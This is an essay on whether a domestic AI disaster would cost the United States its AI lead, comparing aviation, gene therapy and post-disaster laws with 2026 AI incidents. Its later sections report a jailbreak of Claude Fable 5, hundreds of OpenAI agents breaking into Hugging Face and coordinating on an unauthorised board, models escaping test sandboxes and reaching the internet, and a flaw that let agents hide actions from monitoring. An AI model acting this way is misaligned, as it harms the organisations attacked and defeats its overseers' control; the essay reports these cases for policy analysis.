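Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, had failed commercially decades before its crash in 2000. Its manufacturers built only 20, and 14 entered airline service, according to *Concorde History*. The British and French governments paid about £1.1 billion to develop and build the first four. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over debris while taking off from Paris, caught fire and crashed, killing 113 people. Both airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003.

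Noise limited where Concorde could fly. An aircraft travelling faster than sound produces a loud boom on the ground, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Concorde therefore had little to offer between New York and Los Angeles, and it lacked the range to cross the Pacific. That left the Atlantic, but local opposition kept it out of New York until late 1977. Air France dropped its Washington route in 1982 because of low demand, according to *Concorde operational history*.

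Concorde was also very expensive to run. The Christian Science Monitor's *Supersonic swan song* says it burned more than three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, so the 1970s oil crisis hit it hard. By the 1990s a return ticket could cost $10,000, according to Michigan Public (2023).

The crash probably did bring Concorde's retirement forward by some years, although nobody had built one for two decades and no airline wanted more. British Airways had earned an operating profit from Concorde before 2000. After the crash, its staff worked for more than a year to satisfy regulators, with changes that included new tyres and Kevlar-lined fuel tanks, according to AirlineRatings. By the time passenger flights resumed in November 2001, the September 11 attacks had cut demand for air travel. Neither airline made money from Concorde after that, AIN (2003) reported, and the manufacturer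 then estimated that future maintenance would cost over $60 million more than the airlines had expected. Air France had recently been filling only about 20 percent of its Concorde seats, its chairman said, as quoted in AVweb's *Boom Goes Bust*.

Giving up a technology weakens a country's leadership only if the technology turns out to be worth having. While Europe and the Soviet Union were developing supersonic airliners such as Concorde, American officials worried that the United States would quickly lose its share of the airliner market, according to CityLab's *9 Years Later, Nobody Misses the Concorde* (2012). The government paid for an American supersonic design, but Congress ended the funding in 1971 after objections to the plane's cost and noise. American companies went on to dominate the market for years with large, slower jets such as the 747.

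### The Comet and Britain's lost lead

Britain's Comet is closer to what proponents of the domestic-disaster argument fear. Built by de Havilland, it was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, entering service in May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's 707. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them and resumed flights in March. In April, another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly.

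Government engineers put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights. After the equivalent of a few thousand flights, it burst. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal, a problem known as fatigue. The engineers found this cause within months, but de Havilland needed four years to bring a redesigned Comet into service. It started flying passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the Boeing 707. De Havilland built just over 100 Comets of all types, while Boeing built more than 800 of the 707.

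The accidents hurt de Havilland, but Boeing had other advantages. It had committed its own money to a jet prototype in 1952, before either breakup, and US Air Force orders for hundreds of tankers based on that prototype helped pay for the tooling. The 707 was also faster than the redesigned Comet and carried about twice as many passengers, so each seat cost less to fly. Without the accidents, de Havilland would probably have sold more Comets in the 1950s and had more money for a successor, but it would still have had to compete with a larger aircraft from a richer company with a much bigger home market.

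Britain published the investigation's findings, which Boeing and Douglas could use to design their own jets. This made all jet travel safer, but it also helped Britain's competitors learn from losses that Britain had suffered. Similarly, if an American AI company published a full account of a disaster, Chinese developers could learn from it. That is a weak reason for secrecy, because American companies would need the same information to avoid repeating the accident.

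### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by adding or altering genes in a patient's cells. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later, on September 17, 1999. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The trial's leading scientist also had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the research.

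The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspended the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and the government tightened its monitoring of trials elsewhere. Companies and investors lost interest in the field, and Gelsinger's death was only one of the reasons. In 2002, doctors in France reported that a child they had treated for an immune disorder had developed leukaemia, and a second case followed. The FDA responded in January 2003 by pausing about 30 American trials that used similar viruses.

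In October 2003, China became the first country with a commercial gene therapy when it approved Gendicine, a treatment for head and neck cancer made by the Shenzhen company SiBiono. Many Western scientists considered the evidence for Gendicine weak, though an American observer at the time could have seen its approval as the loss of leadership that the domestic-disaster argument predicts. American and European regulators never approved it, and an American company failed to get a similar product past the FDA.

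The United States later regained its lead in gene therapy. In 2017 the FDA approved Kymriah, which alters a patient's immune cells so that they attack leukaemia, and Luxturna, which treats an inherited form of blindness. Kymriah came from research at the University of Pennsylvania, where Gelsinger had died. The United States still had the universities, public research money and investors that the field needed, and high American drug prices promised large returns. Researchers also turned to viruses that provoked weaker immune reactions. The American lead is not secure, since China has become a major centre for trials of altered immune cells.

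Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because the viruses that researchers used in 1999 were too dangerous for many treatments. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the domestic-disaster argument. A death in a trial can slow a young field for years, but a competitor benefits only if it uses that time to build something better, which SiBiono, unlike Boeing, did not do.

### The conditions for recovery

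No single condition separates the technologies that recovered from those that didn't. Airlines survived even though they had fewer users than cars and the harm from their accidents was much more concentrated. The Comet's investigators found the fault quickly, but Britain still lost the market. Demand and the strength of competitors seem to matter most in these cases, but five cases chosen because they are famous can't establish how much each condition matters.

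Strong demand makes it likely that Americans would keep using AI after a disaster. It does less to protect the American lead in building AI, because customers could switch to foreign models, as airlines did when they chose the Boeing 707 over the British Comet.

| Condition | Cars and airliners | Concorde | Comet | American gene therapy | Why AI might recover | Why AI might not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
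| Existing users | Millions of car owners by 1921; less than a third of Americans flew in 1956 | A small number of wealthy travellers | A few airlines | Patients in trials | Many people and companies already use AI | People who use chatbots may not defend AI agents or larger models |
| Substitutes | Few for many journeys | Ordinary jets | Piston airliners, then the 707 | Often none for rare inherited diseases | No other tool performs as many tasks | Customers can return to older software or choose foreign models |
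| Concentration of harm | Scattered on the roads; concentrated in air crashes | 113 deaths in one crash | 56 deaths in two accidents | One death, followed by leukaemia cases abroad | Many possible failures would be small and scattered | One fault in a widely used model could harm many people at once |
| Speed of learning | Decades of gradual improvement | More than a year to modify the aircraft | Months to find the cause, four years to return | 18 years from Gelsinger's death to the 2017 approvals | A developer can quickly update a model for all its users | Failures are hard to explain, and AI has no equivalent of the NTSB |
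| Economics | Strong and growing demand | High costs and almost no sales | Good early demand, then a cheaper competitor | Little revenue at first, high prices later | Demand is strong and companies are investing heavily | Investors are counting on future revenue and could withdraw after a disaster |

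## Regulation before a disaster and regulation after one

The domestic-disaster argument assumes that rules written after a disaster harm a country more than rules written beforehand. The 1958 aviation law counts against this, because Congress passed it after a series of collisions and it helped airlines grow. Other post-disaster laws have a more mixed record, and early rules have sometimes been harmful too.

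### How disasters lead to laws

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a neglected problem onto the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997), which examines how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In his definition, such an event is also rare and harms a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so officials have no time to prepare a response before people demand one.

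Birkland found that the policy response to a disaster depends heavily on whether organised groups already have proposals. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Hurricanes led to less new policy, partly because no comparable group of specialists was pressing for it.

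If Birkland is right, a disaster mainly changes which existing proposals can pass. This gives AI safety advocates a reason to draft rules now, even if Congress won't adopt them yet.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein are more pessimistic in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of examples. After a frightening event, those who know little about the danger treat other people's alarm as evidence and become alarmed themselves. News coverage supplies more examples, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade and argue that activists, officials or companies can start one deliberately.

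One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. Alarm about the site in the late 1970s helped produce the 1980 Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had established serious harm to the residents' health, and that the law diverted money from worse hazards. An AI disaster could easily start a similar cascade, since few voters could judge for themselves how likely another disaster was.

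### The record of post-disaster laws

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the standard example of a hasty law. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after an accounting scandal, and in June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a multibillion-dollar fraud. Five weeks later, President Bush signed the act, which changed how American public companies are run and audited. Three House members and no senators voted against the final bill.

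The legal scholar Roberta Romano attacked the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She compared several of its main provisions, such as fully independent audit committees and limits on the non-audit services auditors could sell to clients, with existing research on whether such measures worked. Most of the studies suggested that the provisions would do little to prevent fraud. She also found that many of them were old ideas reformers had promoted for years, so having proposals ready before a crisis does not guarantee that they are good.

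The costs were higher than regulators had predicted. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that management's yearly review of financial controls would cost about $91,000 per company. In a 2005 survey by an association of financial executives, large companies reported spending an average of $4.4 million in the first year. The comparison exaggerates the error, because the official estimate included small companies and left out auditors' fees.

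Later research was more favorable to the law. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of studies and found that compliance costs had fallen over time and that financial reporting seemed to have improved, though they could not confidently attribute the improvement to the law. Critics had also warned that foreign companies would list their shares in London instead of New York. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz (2009) found that changes in the kinds of companies seeking a listing explained New York's loss of listings. This is some of the most relevant evidence for the AI argument because it concerns a country's lead over foreign competitors. The rushed law seems to have done little harm to that lead.

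American drug laws are a stronger counterexample. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law at the time did not require safety tests, and officials could seize the product only because the company called it an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. A broader food and drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it, and the bill became law in 1938.

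The 1962 amendments followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble until the thalidomide story reached the American press. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative.

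The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments did patients more harm than good, because the number of new drugs each year fell by more than half. Part of that fall began before 1962, and the number fell in other countries too. The amendments also had benefits that a count of new drugs leaves out. A government review of more than 3,000 drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 found that nearly a third of them did not work as claimed. Both requirements remain central to American drug law, and the United States is still a leading source of new medicines.

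### Early rules can also be wrong

David Collingridge explained why regulating early is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A government can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. He gives the example of a British royal commission that, in the early years of the car, thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

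An 1865 British law limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The law was written for heavy steam engines, but Parliament did not free light vehicles from most of these limits until 1896, by which time Germany and France had car industries. The law probably wasn't the only reason Britain's car industry started late, but it shows how an early rule can stay in force after the technology has changed.

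Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to reverse. American biologists did roughly this in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. They paused some experiments and met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss precautions. The National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines the next year and relaxed them as experiments did not produce the feared harms. American companies later led the new biotechnology industry. But no disaster occurred, so it is unknown whether the guidelines would have calmed the public after one.

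### Whether early rules soften the reaction

Thalidomide and Three Mile Island cast doubt on some proponents' hope that early rules would make the public calmer if a disaster happened anyway. The United States had relatively few thalidomide victims because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used a 1938 law to hold up the drug's approval while she asked for better evidence of safety. Although that law had worked very well, Congress still passed a stricter one. Public support for nuclear power fell sharply after Three Mile Island, even though American plants had already gone through years of demanding licensing.

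Rules that exist before a disaster may help by giving officials a narrow way to respond to one. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded that model for 20 months while other airliners kept flying. After Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, drug regulators could suspend trials at one university. In both cases, the regulator could act against the suspected source of the danger without stopping the whole industry.

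A regulator needs the public's trust to be effective. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the accident discredited the agency. Japan set up a new regulator in 2012, and plants had to meet new standards before they could restart. Weak early oversight may therefore be more harmful than it seems, because the government has to rebuild the regulator during the crisis.

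### What advocates want and what already exists

In the November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, Egan and colleagues accept much of Collingridge's dilemma. They say that early proposals will inevitably rest on projections, but they argue that waiting for full evidence is dangerous because effective protections take time to develop. They want the government to build the ability to spot risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents.

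To spot risks, the government would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) its lead agency on AI risk and fund it well enough to evaluate advanced models. Congress would protect employees who report dangers. To make policy faster, a group led by White House science and national security officials would plan for particular scenarios and report regularly to Congress. To prepare for incidents, agencies and companies would update the government's response guides, hold joint exercises and review what went wrong afterwards.

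Most of these measures apply to the government and would place little burden on AI companies, but more demanding laws already exist. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and they cover American companies that offer such models in Europe. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft.

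California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as sharing a core template. They mainly address catastrophic risk, which the New York law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* adds that the incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading the developer's control.

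| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Models covered by the main safety duties | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Closely follows California and New York |
| Testing | Compulsory evaluations, including simulated attacks | Developers publish and follow their own safety framework | Developers publish and follow their own safety framework | Same, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
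| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Compulsory |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws let developers decide how to test their models, so a company could comply by following a weak framework. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may still have no power to require a stronger framework.

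The fines are small for the companies involved. New York's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even a $3 million fine would be less than 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. The law is more useful for the information it gives the state. Large developers must send the state a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments every quarter and report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering kill switches, which would isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control.

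In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to stop states from regulating AI development. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls this a conscious decision not to regulate. Trump's June 2 executive order offered only voluntary testing, and within ten days his administration had taken a powerful model off the market.

### The Fable 5 directive

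On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against such use.

Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that users could get around those safeguards, known as jailbreaking. Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

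The government gave more than one reason for its export controls on Anthropic. Trump adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites an unnamed person who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A senior White House official called the controls a last resort.

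Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said new releases across the industry would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later said that even much weaker models could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. The company has an obvious interest in this account, and the public can't fully check it.

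The government had to stretch the law to act. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But Commerce had long said in published opinions that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

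Commerce soon eased the restriction, letting selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also rejects more harmless coding requests. The company also agreed to report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

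Before the controls ended, Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz, who both write about China, compared the directive to Beijing's treatment of Jack Ma, a co-founder of the technology company Alibaba. Ma criticised Chinese regulators in 2020, and the authorities then cancelled the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. A wider crackdown on technology companies followed. Wang and Gewirtz say Alibaba has since lost about two-thirds of its market value and Chinese venture capital has collapsed. They argue that self-destructive American actions may threaten AI's development more than Chinese competition does.

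Wang and Gewirtz reach nearly the same conclusion as the domestic-disaster argument, but without assuming a disaster. They blame a breakdown of trust between the government and AI companies, and they criticise executives who make frightening claims about AI without a plan to work with officials on the danger. Their comparison with China's crackdown has limits, as they partly acknowledge when they say the United States is unlikely to suffer as badly. The Chinese crackdown lasted much longer and hit far more companies. Chinese AI developers also largely caught up with American ones afterwards, so damage to a country's technology companies doesn't always lead to a loss of AI leadership.

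The episode is poor evidence about how Americans would react to an AI disaster. Nobody had died, Congress had not acted, and the pressure came from a company and officials rather than frightened voters. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute affected the decision, but other companies might have been treated more gently.

It does show how a government without a suitable power can restrict more than it intended. Officials were worried about one technique and about access by foreign adversaries, but the result was a worldwide shutdown. The restriction then affected OpenAI, which had no part in the dispute but agreed, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

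Testing before release did not prevent any of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company, the American and British governments and outside groups had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards. They lacked an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was and when the government should step in. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. This supports Egan and colleagues' proposal to prepare decisions in advance more than their proposal to expand testing.

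It is uncertain how much harm the shutdown did. Critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, but it lasted less than three weeks, so it can't have given them much. The Commerce Department could also end the controls with a letter, whereas Congress would have to repeal or amend a law passed after a real disaster. Most of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, is still in force more than twenty years later.

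## What AI accidents have led to so far

Self-driving cars have the longest public accident record of any form of AI, going back to a pedestrian's death in 2018. AI agents have a much shorter record, but in 2026 they broke into other organisations' computer systems on such a scale that the White House, the Senate and more than a dozen states became involved.

### Uber and Cruise

On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

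Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests eight days after the crash. Uber stopped testing everywhere and resumed on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December. Investors still valued its self-driving unit at $7.25 billion in April 2019. Uber sold the unit to Aurora, a smaller company, in December 2020. The crash may have had little to do with the sale, because the pandemic had cut demand for rides and Uber badly needed to reduce its losses.

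The crash also affected the rest of the industry. Surveys by the motoring association AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 percent in late 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018. A Senate bill that would have exempted tens of thousands of self-driving cars a year from existing safety standards lapsed at the end of 2018, although some senators had objected to it before the crash. But Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, started charging for rides in Tempe and nearby suburbs less than nine months after Herzberg's death.

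Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, fared much worse after an accident that killed nobody. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She was seriously injured.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video with the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. The firm did not find that the employees had meant to deceive anyone, but it blamed poor leadership and an adversarial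 attitude to regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators.

By then Cruise had stopped driverless service nationwide, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the cost, the time needed to expand the service and growing competition. GM might have quit for those reasons even without the collision, since Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable accident. But Cruise lost a year to the collision and its own handling of it, while Waymo was expanding. Five months after the collision, California regulators allowed Waymo to extend its paid driverless service to Los Angeles.

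### Waymo's growth and its freeway ban

Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, across 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Hubbard (2026), citing state data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger, so the number of rides may make the business look stronger than it is. AAA found in early 2025 that 61 percent of US drivers were afraid of riding in a self-driving car, but Waymo needs only a minority of people to use its service.

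Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some of them passed stopped school buses. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after some drove into freeway construction zones, and resumed freeway rides in July. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says that three robotaxis had entered a closed construction zone and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. No one was hurt in the construction zone.

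Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It still operates on California's surface streets, and the DMV will review the ban once the company shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The ban will make some trips longer and could raise their cost. California's record month came before the ban, so it isn't evidence of how passengers have responded.

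Other companies have not faced the same restriction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) contrasts the ban with the plans of Aurora, which bought Uber's unit and wants another 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026 and 30,000 by 2030. The article also reports that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 self-driving car crashes reported in California in 2026. Waymo runs far more cars than its competitors, so these totals are weak evidence of whether it is more dangerous. Its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

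In self-driving cars, the company that had the accident suffered most of the damage, and one of its competitors took over the market. But a country with only a few leading companies can lose much of its lead when one fails, and the American robotaxi business depended heavily on Waymo after GM left. Only a few American companies build the most advanced AI models, so losing one could matter a great deal.

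### The Hugging Face break-in and other intrusions

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was much larger than it first appeared. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

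The harm was small for an attack of that size. The agents reached five customer datasets but did not affect Hugging Face's models or applications, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. In the preceding weeks, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review the incident, but only the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).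 Their review leaves out most of the time in which OpenAI could have noticed the problem.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also told California investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, and it reported a fourth case in September. An OpenAI spokesperson says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

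### How the companies responded

In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the stage of training that prepares its latest models for release. It also postponed its largest planned training run until August 28.

The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet in September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and the agents found weaknesses that let them reach the internet.

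Some of that work helped other companies too. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in popular web software, and Brotli's developers released updated versions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

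Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Coordination is harder because rivals must agree, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

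These pauses don't fit the domestic-disaster argument very well, because they didn't depend on voters, legislators or customers turning against AI. OpenAI stopped its September training because it could not reliably contain its models, and it would have had the same reason to stop if the public had never heard of the problem. Poor safety can evidently delay a company's work without any backlash, which is a simpler argument for safeguards than the one these advocates make.

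### How governments responded

In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent the company 16 questions. He called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026).

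The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Axios reported in September that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so the break-in may not have caused it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

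The White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

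After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). A new federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the White House endorsed this light approach while concern about AI safety was still rising.

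California has gone furthest. On November 16, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would mean little to OpenAI unless the court counted a very large number of violations. More seriously, Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

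A few days before California sued, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a more ambitious lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. They want the companies to pause further AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which relays a MediaPost report. A court-ordered pause would be the kind of restriction that proponents of the domestic-disaster argument fear, but judges would probably be reluctant to halt an entire industry before a trial.

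### How much the intrusions slowed American AI

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and the August pause covered only part of its training. The company still began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on September 3. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which may turn out to be a longer delay. Even with that delay, OpenAI appears to have lost weeks or months, and Anthropic had a shorter interruption.

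OpenAI's customers don't seem to have left. Axios reported in late September, citing unnamed sources, that the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Earlier reports put it at just over $40 billion in mid-August. The two figures may not be comparable, and contracts can take months to end, but neither figure fits easily with a large loss of customers.

Regulators have taken up executives' time over the intrusions but have not stopped any training. The federal government had acted much more forcefully in June, when it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a preceding accident. A break-in by hundreds of agents then led to a voluntary accord, so the severity of an AI incident has so far been a poor predictor of Washington's response.

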